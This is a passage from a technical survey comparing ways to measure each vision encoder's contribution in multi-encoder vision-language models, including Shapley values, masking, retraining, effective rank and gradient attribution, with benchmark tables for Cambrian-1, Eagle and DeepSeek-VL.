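The two measures also rank DINOv2 differently in the 13B version. Masking it lowers the Vision-Centric score by 2.5 points, more than masking SigLIP (1.0) or CLIP (0.3), yet DINOv2 has the lowest Shapley value of the four encoders. CLIP adds 7.1 points when no other encoder is on, compared with 1.6 for DINOv2, but the other encoders can replace nearly all of CLIP's contribution and less of DINOv2's. Removal losses, including losses for pairs, are therefore more useful than Shapley values for deciding which encoder to switch off.

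*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) shows this problem with a chain of three variables. The second variable is the first plus noise, the third is the second plus noise, and the outcome is the third plus noise. Once the third variable is known, the other two don't help predict the outcome. The first and second still get Shapley values of 0.33 and 0.83, out of a total of 3, because each helps when the third is missing.

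Zheng and Raskutti propose taking the smallest gain over all contexts instead of the average. For text in Cambrian-1 8B, the smallest gains are 52.0 points for ConvNeXt, 2.0 for SigLIP, 1.9 for CLIP and −0.4 for DINOv2, so only ConvNeXt is clearly irreplaceable. Their proof assumes that a variable which adds nothing to some combination also adds nothing to any larger one. The visual scores don't fit this assumption, because CLIP adds nothing to ConvNeXt alone (−0.3 points) but adds 15.5 points once DINOv2 is also on.

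Ding and colleagues object more generally that a single score mixes how well an encoder performs alone with how hard it is to replace.

### Interactions between two encoders

The interaction of encoders A and B measures how far their joint contribution differs from the sum of their separate ones:

I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

A negative result means that the encoders partly replace each other, and a positive result means that their combined gain is greater than the sum of their separate gains.

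On OCR & Chart, DeepSeek-VL scores 53.96 with both encoders, 27.80 with only SigLIP, 27.53 with only SAM and 6.77 with neither. Relative to the score with neither encoder, SigLIP alone adds 21.0 points, SAM alone adds 20.8 and both together add 47.2. The interaction is the 5.4 points by which the joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains (53.96 − 27.80 − 27.53 + 6.77). With two encoders, each encoder's Shapley value is its gain alone plus half of the interaction, which gives 23.7 points for SigLIP and 23.5 for SAM.

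Most of the text score is therefore the sum of the two encoders' separate contributions, with a small bonus, the interaction, for having both. This bonus may be an artifact of blanking. If blanking one stream disrupts the processing of the other, both single-encoder scores are too low, which makes the interaction too high. If each score were 2.7 points too low, that would account for the whole bonus.

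The same pair overlaps heavily on General questions, where each encoder alone adds about 30 points but the two together add only 38.8, so the interaction is −21.1. On Vision-Centric questions, the interaction is −4.8. These figures measure overlap in the questions each encoder lets the model answer. SAM and SigLIP could still support the same answer with quite different information. Ding and colleagues estimate overlap from the features instead.

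In models with more than two encoders, the interaction between two encoders also depends on which others are on. In Cambrian-1 13B, the Vision-Centric interaction between CLIP and SigLIP is zero when the other two encoders are off and −7.1 when ConvNeXt is on. In Eagle-X5, ConvNeXt and Pix2Struct overlap, with an interaction of −27.1 on text when the other three encoders are on.

### What Shapley values inherit from masking

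Averaging over more combinations does not remove the damage that blank features cause, and can add to it. A CUR compares the intact model with the same model with one blank stream. A Shapley value for four encoders uses 16 scores, 11 of which come from models with at least two blank streams.

On General questions, Eagle-X4 scores 66.48 with all four encoders on and 25.60 with all off, so there are 40.9 points to divide. EVA-02 gets 53.0 points, more than the total. The other three encoders get negative values, meaning that they lower the score on average: −3.6 for ConvNeXt, −3.8 for CLIP and −4.8 for Pix2Struct.

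ConvNeXt's negative Shapley value comes almost entirely from one comparison, which has a weight of 1/4. With only ConvNeXt on, the model scores 6.86, which is 18.7 points lower than with every encoder off. ConvNeXt raises the score in six of the other seven contexts. Its Shapley value therefore mostly reflects how the model performs when the other three encoders are zeroed out. Masking with averages instead of zeros would change the scores and could change the Shapley values a lot.

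Scores from a model trained with some inputs missing, such as BRAVE, are a better basis for Shapley values. *Lluna* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also uses this kind of training. It combines separately pretrained models for inputs such as text, audio and video, and gives the combined model an indicator of which inputs are available.

Negative values also make percentages misleading. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports Shapley values for video, audio and text, using accuracy as v and corrupting inputs instead of removing them. On its synthetic data, Gemini 2.0 has values of 0.07 for video, −0.24 for audio and 0.25 for text. These sum to 0.08, so text's share would be over 300 percent. The benchmark omits the shares in such cases, which include seven of its ten models.

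### Single questions and benchmark averages

The fourth property implies that an encoder's Shapley value on a benchmark is the average of its values on the individual questions. Different patterns across questions can produce the same average. The table shows three invented models that answer no questions correctly with both encoders off.

| How the model uses A and B | Score, A only | Score, B only | Score, both | Shapley values | Interaction |
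|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough for every question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 and 50 | −100 |
| Half the questions need A, half need B | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| Every question needs both | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 and 50 | +100 |

The interaction separates these three, but it can also average out. If either encoder alone were enough for half the questions and the other half needed both, all the scores would be the same as in the second row. Only results for individual questions would show the difference. Wang and colleagues published mostly family averages, so DeepSeek-VL's +5.4 could be an average of strong overlap on some text questions and strong cooperation on others.

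Accuracy is a crude measure for a single question. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022) point out in *MM-SHAP* that it misses reliance whenever the answer is wrong, so they use the model's output probability as v instead. Suppose a model misreads "Elm Street" as "Oak Street" because of its ConvNeXt features. If it is also wrong with ConvNeXt masked, accuracy stays at zero and ConvNeXt gets no credit for the answer it caused. A drop in the probability of "Oak Street" from 0.8 to 0.1 with ConvNeXt masked would reveal the reliance.

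MM-SHAP divides credit between image and text, not between encoders. Its players are words and image patches, and each additional player doubles the number of combinations. Four encoders have 16 combinations and five have 32, which is manageable because the model needs no retraining. An input with 36 patches and 36 pieces of text would have about 5 × 10²¹, so Parcalabescu and Frank estimate the values from a random sample of 2p + 1 combinations for p players, or 145 in this case.

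They then add up the absolute Shapley values for all the text and for all the patches, and report each sum as a share of the total. *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?* (2025) applied this method to four models with 7 billion parameters each. Text accounted for 85 to 97 percent of the total on VQA, a set of general questions about pictures. The image's share was larger when the models explained their answers. In BakLLaVA, for example, the text share fell from 87 percent for answers to 63 percent for explanations.

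A model can have a high text share and still use the picture. In one test, four models had to choose between a photograph's real caption and one that did not fit. Three of them chose correctly in all 100 cases, with text shares of 87 to 96 percent. A model that ignored the photographs should have done little better than guessing. The text includes the question and the instructions, so hiding words can change what the model has to do, and the effect of that change counts as a contribution from text.

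The shares also provide little information about spatial questions. Each model's text share on a test of spatial relations matched, to the nearest percent, its average over all 11 tests in the group, which also covered counting, actions and the presence of objects.

According to *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025), MM-SHAP loses the direction of each contribution and the interactions between inputs, and is sensitive to side effects of masking. Taking absolute values also turns sampling errors into apparent contributions, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel.

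Treating encoders as the players can avoid most of these problems, though masking would still have side effects. The combinations are few enough to calculate every Shapley value exactly, and there is no reason to drop the signs. A researcher could record the probability of the model's original answer for all 16 combinations of encoders on each question, then analyze spatial and text questions separately.

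## Retraining the model without an encoder

Retraining avoids the main weakness of masking, because a model trained without an encoder never receives blank features in that encoder's place. Ding and colleagues retrained Eagle-X5 with every combination of its five encoders. The version with only ConvNeXt and CLIP came within 0.3 points of the version with all five. Leaving out EVA-02 lowered the score by one point, although masking it in a finished model lowers the score by almost eight.

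### Capacity and Necessity

Five encoders have 31 non-empty combinations. Ding and colleagues trained a separate model for each, using the same recipe every time, with Vicuna-7B as the language model and channel concatenation to join the encoders' features. The work took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 650 per model. They then averaged each model's scores on the 16 Cambrian-1 benchmarks.

If v(S) now stands for the score of a model trained with the encoders in S, their two measures for encoder i are:

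Capacity(i) = v(i alone) / v(all five)

Necessity(i) = v(all five) − v(all except i)

The five-encoder model scored 62.54. A model with only EVA-02 scored 57.32, so EVA-02's Capacity is 57.32 / 62.54, or 0.917. A model with the other four encoders scored 61.52, so EVA-02's Necessity is 1.02 points. The right-hand columns of the table give the scores of the single-encoder models.

| Encoder | Capacity | Necessity | General | OCR & Chart | Vision-Centric |
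|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.980 | 2.44 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| EVA-02 | 0.917 | 1.02 | 64.0 | 52.0 | 59.9 |
| CLIP | 0.869 | 0.59 | 64.8 | 40.7 | 57.1 |
| Pix2Struct | 0.840 | 1.02 | 50.1 | 55.4 | 52.9 |
| SAM | 0.706 | 0.32 | 56.3 | 11.9 | 55.6 |
| All five | – | – | 65.7 | 67.0 | 62.6 |

Pix2Struct does much worse than CLIP on General questions and has a lower Capacity but a higher Necessity. ConvNeXt is the only encoder whose removal lowers the overall score by more than about one point. Most of that drop is in text reading, where the score falls by 6.0 points.

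Like the CUR, Capacity divides by the whole score, including the part a model can get without the image. On Knowledge questions, even SAM has a Capacity above 0.95. Ding and colleagues therefore don't use those questions to draw conclusions about encoders.

### A partner for ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt and EVA-02 have the highest Capacities, but they do not make the best pair.

| Encoders | General | OCR & Chart | Vision-Centric | Average | Time per image (ms) |
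|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 64.9 | 66.3 | 59.4 | 61.30 | 205 |
| ConvNeXt + CLIP | 65.4 | 67.3 | 61.5 | 62.28 | 213 |
| ConvNeXt + EVA-02 | 65.1 | 66.4 | 60.9 | 61.77 | 267 |
| ConvNeXt + Pix2Struct | 65.0 | 66.3 | 59.8 | 61.50 | 292 |
| ConvNeXt + SAM | 65.0 | 65.4 | 60.9 | 61.41 | 272 |
| All five | 65.7 | 67.0 | 62.6 | 62.54 | 428 |

Adding CLIP to ConvNeXt closes about four fifths of the gap between ConvNeXt alone and the full set of encoders, and makes the model only slightly slower. Most of the gain is on Vision-Centric questions, though not necessarily on the spatial ones.

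The case for CLIP over EVA-02 is weaker than it looks from the table. In three other pairs, both models contain ConvNeXt and differ only in whether they have CLIP or EVA-02. The CLIP version scores 0.1 points higher when SAM is also present, 0.6 higher with Pix2Struct, and 0.4 lower with both. CLIP still looks like the better choice for an engineer, but mainly because it takes much less compute to run.

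### Where masking and retraining disagree

The next table compares the points lost when an encoder is masked with the points lost when it is left out of training. The masking losses come from Wang and colleagues' scores. They masked a different trained copy of Eagle-X5 and averaged the benchmarks slightly differently.

| Encoder removed | Average, masked | Average, retrained | OCR & Chart, masked | OCR & Chart, retrained | Vision-Centric, masked | Vision-Centric, retrained |
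|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 11.7 | 2.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 6.5 | 2.4 | 20.2 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Pix2Struct | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| CLIP | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| SAM | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The two overall rankings have a correlation of 0.82, but EVA-02 ranks first under masking and ConvNeXt ranks first under retraining. The correlation is rough because there are only five encoders. EVA-02 and Pix2Struct tie in Necessity, and breaking the tie would change the correlation to 0.9 or 0.7, depending on which ranked higher.

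Masking and retraining also disagree more about text than the overall correlation suggests. EVA-02 is the second most important encoder for reading when measured by masking, but no more important than CLIP or SAM when measured by retraining.

The difference is even larger when only one encoder is left. In the next table, "trained alone" means a model trained with only that encoder from the start, and "masked" means the five-encoder model with the other four streams set to zero.

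| Only encoder | OCR & Chart, trained alone | OCR & Chart, masked | General, trained alone | General, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 66.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 56.9 |
| Pix2Struct | 55.4 | 15.3 | 50.1 | 28.1 |
| EVA-02 | 51.99 | 10.68 | 64.0 | 64.6 |
| CLIP | 40.7 | 10.1 | 64.8 | 51.9 |
| SAM | 11.9 | 7.7 | 56.3 | 31.0 |

A model trained with EVA-02 as its only encoder can learn to read text in images fairly well. The five-encoder model can barely read text from EVA-02's stream, but it answers General questions from that stream as well as the EVA-02-only model does.

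Both results can be right because training shapes what each encoder contributes. Suppose the five-encoder model learns early to read street signs from ConvNeXt's features. It then already gives the correct answers high probability, so the updates that would teach EVA-02 to represent letters, or teach the projector to pass them on, are small. A model with only EVA-02 keeps making reading errors, and the updates stay large until EVA-02 improves. Shi and colleagues unfroze EVA-02 and found that it can improve a lot this way.

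So 51.99 measures how well a model can learn to read with EVA-02, while 10.68 measures how well one particular model reads when every stream except EVA-02's is set to zero. Some of the difference may still come from the zeros disrupting the model.

An early study of encoder combinations had the same problem, even though it didn't use zeros. In *One does not fit all!*, Geigle, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined an object detector with two versions of CLIP, one convolutional and one that divides the image into patches. They trained models with all seven combinations on six tasks, then deleted one encoder's tokens from the input of the two-encoder models at test time. Deleting the more important encoder's tokens lowered scores on question answering and reasoning by 20 to 40 percent, and left the models almost unable to match images with captions.

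Geigle and colleagues suspected that removing an encoder did damage partly because they had never trained the models with one missing. When they dropped encoders at random during training, the models performed better with an encoder missing, but usually scored somewhat lower with both present. On GQA, for example, the model with the detector and the patch version of CLIP fell from 55.6 to 54.5.

### How much a single training run can show

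For four of the five encoders, a model retrained without the encoder did worse on Vision-Centric questions than a model with the encoder masked. Removing CLIP, for instance, lowered the score by 1.9 points with retraining and by 0.1 with masking. This is unexpected, because a retrained model can adapt to the missing encoder and should usually do at least as well.

One likely reason is that Ding and colleagues trained each combination only once, so the five-encoder model may have scored high by chance. Its Vision-Centric score of 62.6 is the highest of all 31 models, and every Vision-Centric Necessity is measured from it. If that score were 1.5 points too high, each of those Necessities would be too high by the same amount.

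Results from the other models support this suspicion. Pix2Struct has a Vision-Centric Necessity of 2.0 points, but adding it to the seven smaller combinations with ConvNeXt lowered the Vision-Centric score in four of them, with an average change of −0.1 across all seven.

The same doubt applies to the paper's conclusion that Vision-Centric scores keep improving up to five encoders. Models with one encoder average 57.0, those with two average 60.3, those with three 60.4 and those with four 60.6. The score of 62.6 with five encoders comes from one run. The model with only SAM and EVA-02 reached 62.0, more than any combination of three or four encoders.

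Wang and colleagues also retrained a few of these combinations, which gives a rough check.

| Encoders | Masked, Wang and colleagues | Retrained, Wang and colleagues | Retrained, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 46.5 | 51.6 | 57.3 |
| EVA-02 + ConvNeXt | 62.5 | 61.0 | 61.8 |
| All except SAM | 64.7 | 62.1 | 62.2 |

The two retrained scores for EVA-02 alone differ by almost six points, which is too much for a slightly different average to explain. Wang and colleagues take the masked models' higher scores in the lower two rows as a sign that training with more encoders adds some knowledge. But the masked model may come from a better training run. With no encoder missing, Ding and colleagues' own five-encoder model scored 2.4 points below the one that Wang and colleagues masked.

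Repeating the training runs would help distinguish real differences between models from variation between runs. Geigle and colleagues trained every model three times. The standard deviation between runs was 0.1 to 0.6 points on GQA and 2 to 7 points on matching COCO images with captions. Their best result on the matching task came from combining the two weakest encoders, but it beat the best single encoder by only 0.4 points, far less than the variation between runs. An average over 16 benchmarks should vary less than a score on one task, but a half-point difference between two of Ding and colleagues' models is still weak evidence.

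The result for ConvNeXt doesn't depend on any single run. All 16 models with ConvNeXt scored between 65.4 and 67.3 on OCR & Chart, and none of the 15 without it scored above 61.0. Masking and retraining therefore both indicate that ConvNeXt is the most important encoder for text, but they give different results for how hard it is to replace.

### Effective rank

Ding and colleagues also looked for a property of the features that would explain why some combinations work better than others. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of feature vectors uses. For a matrix with singular values σₖ, whose squares measure how much the features vary along each direction, it is:

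pₖ = σₖ² / Σⱼσⱼ²

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

If features vary equally along four directions, each share pₖ is 0.25 and the effective rank is 4. If one direction accounts for 70 percent of the variation and three others for 10 percent each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

They calculated this for each encoder's features just before the projector. The table shows the average for models with one encoder, two encoders and all five.

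| Encoder | Alone | In pairs | In the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.8 | 64.7 | 66.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 54.0 | 54.9 | 27.5 |
| EVA-02 | 44.0 | 40.9 | 33.4 |
| Pix2Struct | 39.3 | 29.8 | 26.6 |
| SAM | 17.5 | 11.7 | 5.6 |

CLIP is the only encoder whose effective rank is higher in the full model than alone. Ding and colleagues suggest that a good pair combines an encoder that keeps its rank during joint training, such as ConvNeXt, with one whose rank grows, such as CLIP. They attribute the general decline in rank to the projector, which compresses the features of all the encoders into the same 4,096 numbers.

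The evidence for this explanation is weak. Effective rank and average score correlate at 0.89 across the single-encoder models, calculated from the published figures, but the correlation falls to 0.52 without SAM. Ding and colleagues point out that CLIP, EVA-02 and SAM are about the same size, so parameter count can't explain the differences between their scores. EVA-02 has a lower rank than CLIP but a higher score, so rank explains only SAM's low score.

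Across all 31 models, the score correlates with the encoders' total effective rank at 0.67. Part of this correlation must come from the number of encoders, since adding encoders usually raises both the total rank and the score. Among models with the same number of encoders, the number of parameters predicted the score better than rank did.

ConvNeXt's results also fit the explanation poorly. Its average rank in pairs is almost the same as its rank alone, but the standard deviation is 11.9, so the rank changed a lot depending on which encoder it was paired with. In the full model, ConvNeXt's rank is about half of what it was alone, but it is still the hardest encoder to replace.

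A low effective rank doesn't necessarily mean that features contain little information, either, because details that matter for an answer can lie along directions with little variation. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* gives some indirect support for this. It predicts how well an encoder will work by comparing its features with a language model's. Rescaling the features so that every direction varied about equally raised the rank correlation between these predictions and the trained models' scores from 0.19 to 0.78.

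Ding and colleagues describe their rule about pairs as a heuristic for these five encoders and leave open whether it applies to others. They tested it only with channel concatenation, where all encoders share one projector. In a model like Cambrian-1, each encoder has its own matrices in the aggregator, so the argument about a shared projector doesn't apply there.

### Similarity between the encoders' features

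Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of features are, even if the vectors have different lengths. It checks whether inputs that look alike in one set also look alike in the other. In its usual linear form, with X and Y for the centred features of the same inputs and ‖·‖ for the square root of the sum of squared entries, it is:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

A CKA of 1 means that the two sets of features are identical except for rotation and overall scale. Ding and colleagues compared CLIP's features with those of the other four encoders.

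| CLIP and | General | OCR & Chart | Vision-Centric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| EVA-02 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| SAM | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Pix2Struct | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

CLIP pairs best with ConvNeXt, whose features are among the most similar to its own, and not with Pix2Struct, whose features differ most. This suggests that the encoders with the most different features don't always make the best pairs. Similarity measured over a whole benchmark can hide small differences that determine the answers, such as the shape of a letter.

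Ding and colleagues also tried to separate shared from unique information, using a proxy for partial information decomposition based on CKA at the projector. The decomposition divides the information that two sources carry about a target into a part they share, a part unique to each, and synergy, which is available only from the two together. The shared part was about 0.55 to 0.85 of the total, the unique parts were 0.02 or less, and synergy was close to zero.

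The paper takes this as a sign that the encoders contribute largely independent information, which the projector adds up. The lack of synergy fits that reading, but the large shared part and tiny unique parts suggest that the encoders' information overlaps. Neither reading shows much about how far the model relies on each encoder, because the target is the geometry of the projector's features, not the correct answer.

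They also measured how far each encoder's features had moved from their pretrained state, and compared this distance between questions the full model got right and questions it got wrong. On the questions it got right, the features of CLIP and EVA-02 had moved slightly less, and those of Pix2Struct and SAM slightly more. The largest difference was small, at 0.17 standard deviations, and might only reflect which kinds of image the model handles well.

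### CLIP and DINO on equal terms

Eagle-X5 doesn't include DINOv2, so we can't tell from Ding and colleagues' models whether training could replace what DINOv2 contributes. DINOv2 has looked almost useless for text in single-encoder comparisons, but CLIP and DINOv2 differ in their training images as well as in whether they learned from captions.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed that difference. They trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, from scratch with the same architecture, the same 10 million images and the same number of passes through the data. Only CLIP received the captions. The two encoders were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs, at 65.8 and 66.4 percent. The researchers then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and tested the models on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, first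 with Vicuna-7B and then with Qwen2-7B as the language model.

| Questions | CLIP, Vicuna | DINO, Vicuna | CLIP, Qwen2 | DINO, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Reading text | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |

With Vicuna, the only clear difference is in reading text, where CLIP leads by 7.5 points. Captions therefore seem to help an encoder represent letters even when the images are the same. The encoders' features support this, because CLIP kept different characters further apart than DINO did. The average similarity between feature vectors for pictures of different letters and digits was 0.71 for CLIP and 0.88 for DINO.

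Liu and colleagues also report that DINO does slightly better on vision-centric tasks, but this appears only on some datasets. With Qwen2 as the language model, CLIP's lead in reading text shrinks to 3.8 points, and CLIP gains a lead of 3.9 points on General questions. One encoder's advantage over another thus depends partly on the language model.

The encoders in this study are small and were trained on little data by current standards. The scores on documents and charts are also too low to distinguish the encoders well. If each question had four options, guessing would give 25 percent.

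A larger comparison, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), found almost no difference in text reading. It trained both the encoders and the language models from scratch. MetaCLIP learned from image-text pairs, and WebSSL, which uses DINOv2's method, learned from the same images without text and with the same amount of computation. Both encoders kept learning during multimodal training. A third encoder had no separate pretraining, and the computation this saved went into its model's multimodal training. The scores are for language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the 16 Cambrian-1 benchmarks.

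| Encoder | General, 1.7B | OCR & Chart, 1.7B | Vision-Centric, 1.7B | General, 4B | OCR & Chart, 4B | Vision-Centric, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP | 59.4 | 40.3 | 50.2 | 58.4 | 40.3 | 48.1 |
| WebSSL | 60.6 | 39.8 | 55.5 | 60.8 | 41.5 | 49.8 |
| No pretraining | 60.3 | 43.4 | 51.1 | 62.7 | 43.5 | 54.0 |

WebSSL reads text about as well as MetaCLIP and does better on Vision-Centric questions, though its lead on those questions shrinks from 5.3 points in the smaller model to 1.7 in the larger one. The encoder without pretraining reads text best at both model sizes.

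The two studies may disagree about text because they treated the encoders differently. LLaVA-1.5's usual recipe freezes the encoder, so DINO could not learn to represent letters after its own training. Brown and colleagues kept training the encoders, used far more image-text data, and used larger images in the final stage. They also tested a frozen MetaCLIP, which scored 36.6 on OCR & Chart, compared with 40.3 for the trainable one. They did not test a frozen WebSSL, so their results don't show whether freezing hurts an encoder trained without text more than it hurts MetaCLIP.

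Both studies used one encoder at a time, so they measure something like Capacity. They don't show how much DINOv2 adds to a model that already has CLIP or SigLIP.

### Is retraining the ground truth?

Ding and colleagues treat retraining as the reference and masking as an approximation to it. That is reasonable for someone choosing encoders for a new model, but the result holds only for the training recipe used. Switching from Vicuna to Qwen2 changed how the encoders compared in Liu and colleagues' study, as did switching from frozen to trainable encoders in Brown and colleagues'.

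Retraining also takes a lot of compute. A sixth encoder would raise the number of combinations from 31 to 63, and running each three times would triple the compute. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* offers a method for single encoders that needs less compute. It measures whether images with similar features have captions that the language model also represents as similar. Across 70 encoders, this measure predicted the trained models' scores with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.48 to 0.59 for the accuracy of a simple classifier on the encoder's features. The method could help estimate Capacity, but it scores each encoder alone, so it can't determine Necessity, which depends on the other encoders.

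Retraining a model without an encoder doesn't show how much the original model relied on that encoder, because the other encoders can learn to compensate during retraining. The model retrained without ConvNeXt scored 61.0 on OCR & Chart, so the other four encoders had learned to do most of the reading. They may have done less of it in the model with ConvNeXt. Similarly, retraining a model without its geometry features doesn't show whether the original model uses them for spatial questions.

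Brown and colleagues also report results for a model with no vision encoder. It sends image patches through a single linear layer into the language model, which has to learn to process them itself. With 4 billion parameters, it averaged 48.4 over the four benchmark families, against 51.9 for a model with an encoder and the same training budget. The gap was 8.0 points on OCR & Chart and 1.1 on Vision-Centric. Measured by retrained removal, the encoder therefore contributes 3.5 points to the average, although the model with an encoder receives all its image information through that encoder.

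## Tracing a stream through the projector and the language model

Masking and retraining compare scores, which show little about what happens between the image and the answer. Researchers can also record a trained model's internal values and change some of them partway through its computation. To learn about one encoder this way, they have to make the change where its features are still separate from those of the other encoders. A promising test is to replace one encoder's features with those it produces for a slightly different image. No published study appears to have done this in a model that fuses several encoders, so parts of this section describe proposed tests.

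### Where the streams are still separate

With channel concatenation, the streams stay separate up to the projector's input, where a program can read or replace each encoder's block of numbers. After the projector's nonlinear step, every visual token depends on all the encoders. For this reason, Ding and colleagues measured effective rank at the projector's input.

With sequence concatenation, each encoder has its own tokens when they enter the language model. From the first attention layer on, a token can take in information from earlier tokens. If a CLIP token comes just before the DINOv2 token for the same part of the image, the DINOv2 token may contain CLIP's information by the second layer. Replacing one encoder's tokens therefore isolates its stream at the input but not at layer 20.

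In Cambrian-1's aggregator, a researcher can split the output at each grid position exactly into four parts, one per encoder, although the weights still depend on all four encoders. To test one encoder, the researcher has to change that encoder's features at every point where the model repeats the aggregation, as when removing an encoder.

In a model like Eagle, each visual token contains features from all the encoders, so attention to a token can show which part of the image mattered but not which encoder did.

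### Attention patterns and feature changes

Wang and colleagues looked for a link between attention and encoders in a different way. They ran models on MME, a General benchmark, once with all encoders on and once with each encoder on alone. They then compared how the language model's last layer distributed its attention over the visual tokens. With P for the full model's distribution and Q for the single-encoder one, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

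D = Σⱼ Pⱼ ln(Pⱼ / Qⱼ)

| Only encoder on | Eagle-X5 | Eagle-X4 | Cambrian-1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.658 | 1.007 | 0.102 |
| ConvNeXt | 3.004 | infinite | 0.080 |
| EVA-02 | 0.982 | 0.392 | – |
| Pix2Struct | 2.959 | infinite | – |
| SAM | 2.537 | – | – |
| SigLIP | – | – | 0.095 |
| DINOv2 | – | – | 0.128 |

They conclude that EVA-02 dominates in the Eagle models and ConvNeXt in Cambrian-1. The result for Cambrian-1 is weak because all four divergences lie between 0.080 and 0.128, whereas masking clearly showed that ConvNeXt mattered most for reading text. Part of the mismatch may come from the choice of benchmark, since masking ConvNeXt hardly affected General questions either. The same comparison on documents would be a fairer test.

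DINOv2 provides a clearer reason for doubt. With only DINOv2 on, Cambrian-1 8B scores 26.5 on General questions, barely above the 23.3 it scores with every encoder off. Yet the model's attention in this setting has a correlation of 0.94 with the full model's. The model can evidently attend to much the same places without getting the information it needs. Some of the similarity may arise because the model attends to certain positions whatever the image contains. Measuring attention with all four encoders off would show how much.

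In Eagle-X4, the ranking of the encoders also depends on the measure. Pix2Struct's divergence is infinite because the model with only Pix2Struct on gives no attention to some positions that the full model attends to. But of the four encoders, Pix2Struct has the attention pattern that correlates most with the full model's (0.83, against 0.77 for EVA-02). With only Pix2Struct on, the model scores 6.8 on General questions.

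Ding and colleagues also tested how far masking an encoder moves its features at the projector's input. If this distance reflected reliance, the model should change its answer more often on questions where the features moved further. They calculated the correlation between distance and answer changes in 80 groups of results, covering five encoders, four benchmark families and four variants. The strongest correlation was 0.105 in absolute value, and the average was 0.030.

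If masking puts zeros at the projector's input, the distance the features move is the length of the original feature vectors, which doesn't indicate what they encode. These lengths may also vary little between images for the same encoder, which would keep the correlations low. Either way, a large change in a stream's features isn't evidence that the stream matters to the answer.

### Gradients summed over one stream

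Gradients connect an internal change to the answer itself. Suppose a model reads a street sign as "Elm", and the alternative of interest is "Oak". The log-odds of the two answers are

s = ln p(Elm) − ln p(Oak)

A gradient measures how fast s changes as one of the model's internal numbers changes. Let x be the projector's input for all patches, and Cₖ the positions in it that belong to encoder k. "Gradient times input" gives each encoder the credit

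Gₖ = Σ xᵢ · ∂s/∂xᵢ, summed over i in Cₖ

One backward pass through the model gives Gₖ for every encoder. Gₖ doesn't depend on the scale of the features. If an encoder's features were ten times as large and the projector's weights on them a tenth as large, the gradients would also be a tenth as large and Gₖ would stay the same.

The drawback is that a gradient describes only very small changes. When a model is already nearly certain of an answer, slightly more or less evidence makes little difference, so all the gradients can be close to zero. Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b to the actual features:

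Iₖ = Σ (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt, summed over i in Cₖ

These values add up to s(x) − s(b), the whole difference in log-odds between the actual features and the baseline.

In an invented example, CLIP supplies the number 3 and ConvNeXt supplies the number 1. The log-odds are 10(1 − e⁻ʰ), where h is the sum of the two numbers, so h is 4 and the log-odds are 9.82.

| Method | CLIP | ConvNeXt | Sum |
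|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 7.36 | 2.45 | 9.82 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of 2 and 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Loss from zeroing each alone | 3.50 | 0.31 | 3.81 |
| Shapley value, from zeroing | 6.50 | 3.32 | 9.82 |

Gradient times input accounts for only a small part of the 9.82 because the curve is almost flat at h = 4. The third row uses 2 and 1 as the baseline, which could be the two encoders' average features. ConvNeXt is assigned zero in that row because its feature equals its average, although it raises the log-odds by 3.3 on the Shapley measure.

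The baseline therefore determines which question the trace addresses. With zeros, the question is why the model gave this answer instead of the one it would give with blank streams. Averages compare the image with a typical one. With the features of a matching "Oak" sign, the question is which encoder accounts for the difference between the two signs, which is usually what someone tracing an answer wants to know.

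Zeros also share a problem with masking, because the line from zero to the actual features can pass through inputs that never occurred in training. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) tested models on 50,000 captions from their training data, with the right image features, features from other images, or zeros. In models with a multilayer projector, zeros made the captions less probable than features from the wrong images did. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) compared replacements inside the language model of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Averages preserved the model's behaviour more consistently than zeros, random noise or activations from randomly chosen real tokens. Activations from real tokens worked well in some layers, but the results depended on which tokens were chosen.

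A stream's total can also hide large effects that cancel. If half of DINOv2's features add 5 to the log-odds and the rest subtract 5, its total is zero. Reporting the positive and negative parts separately would reveal this.

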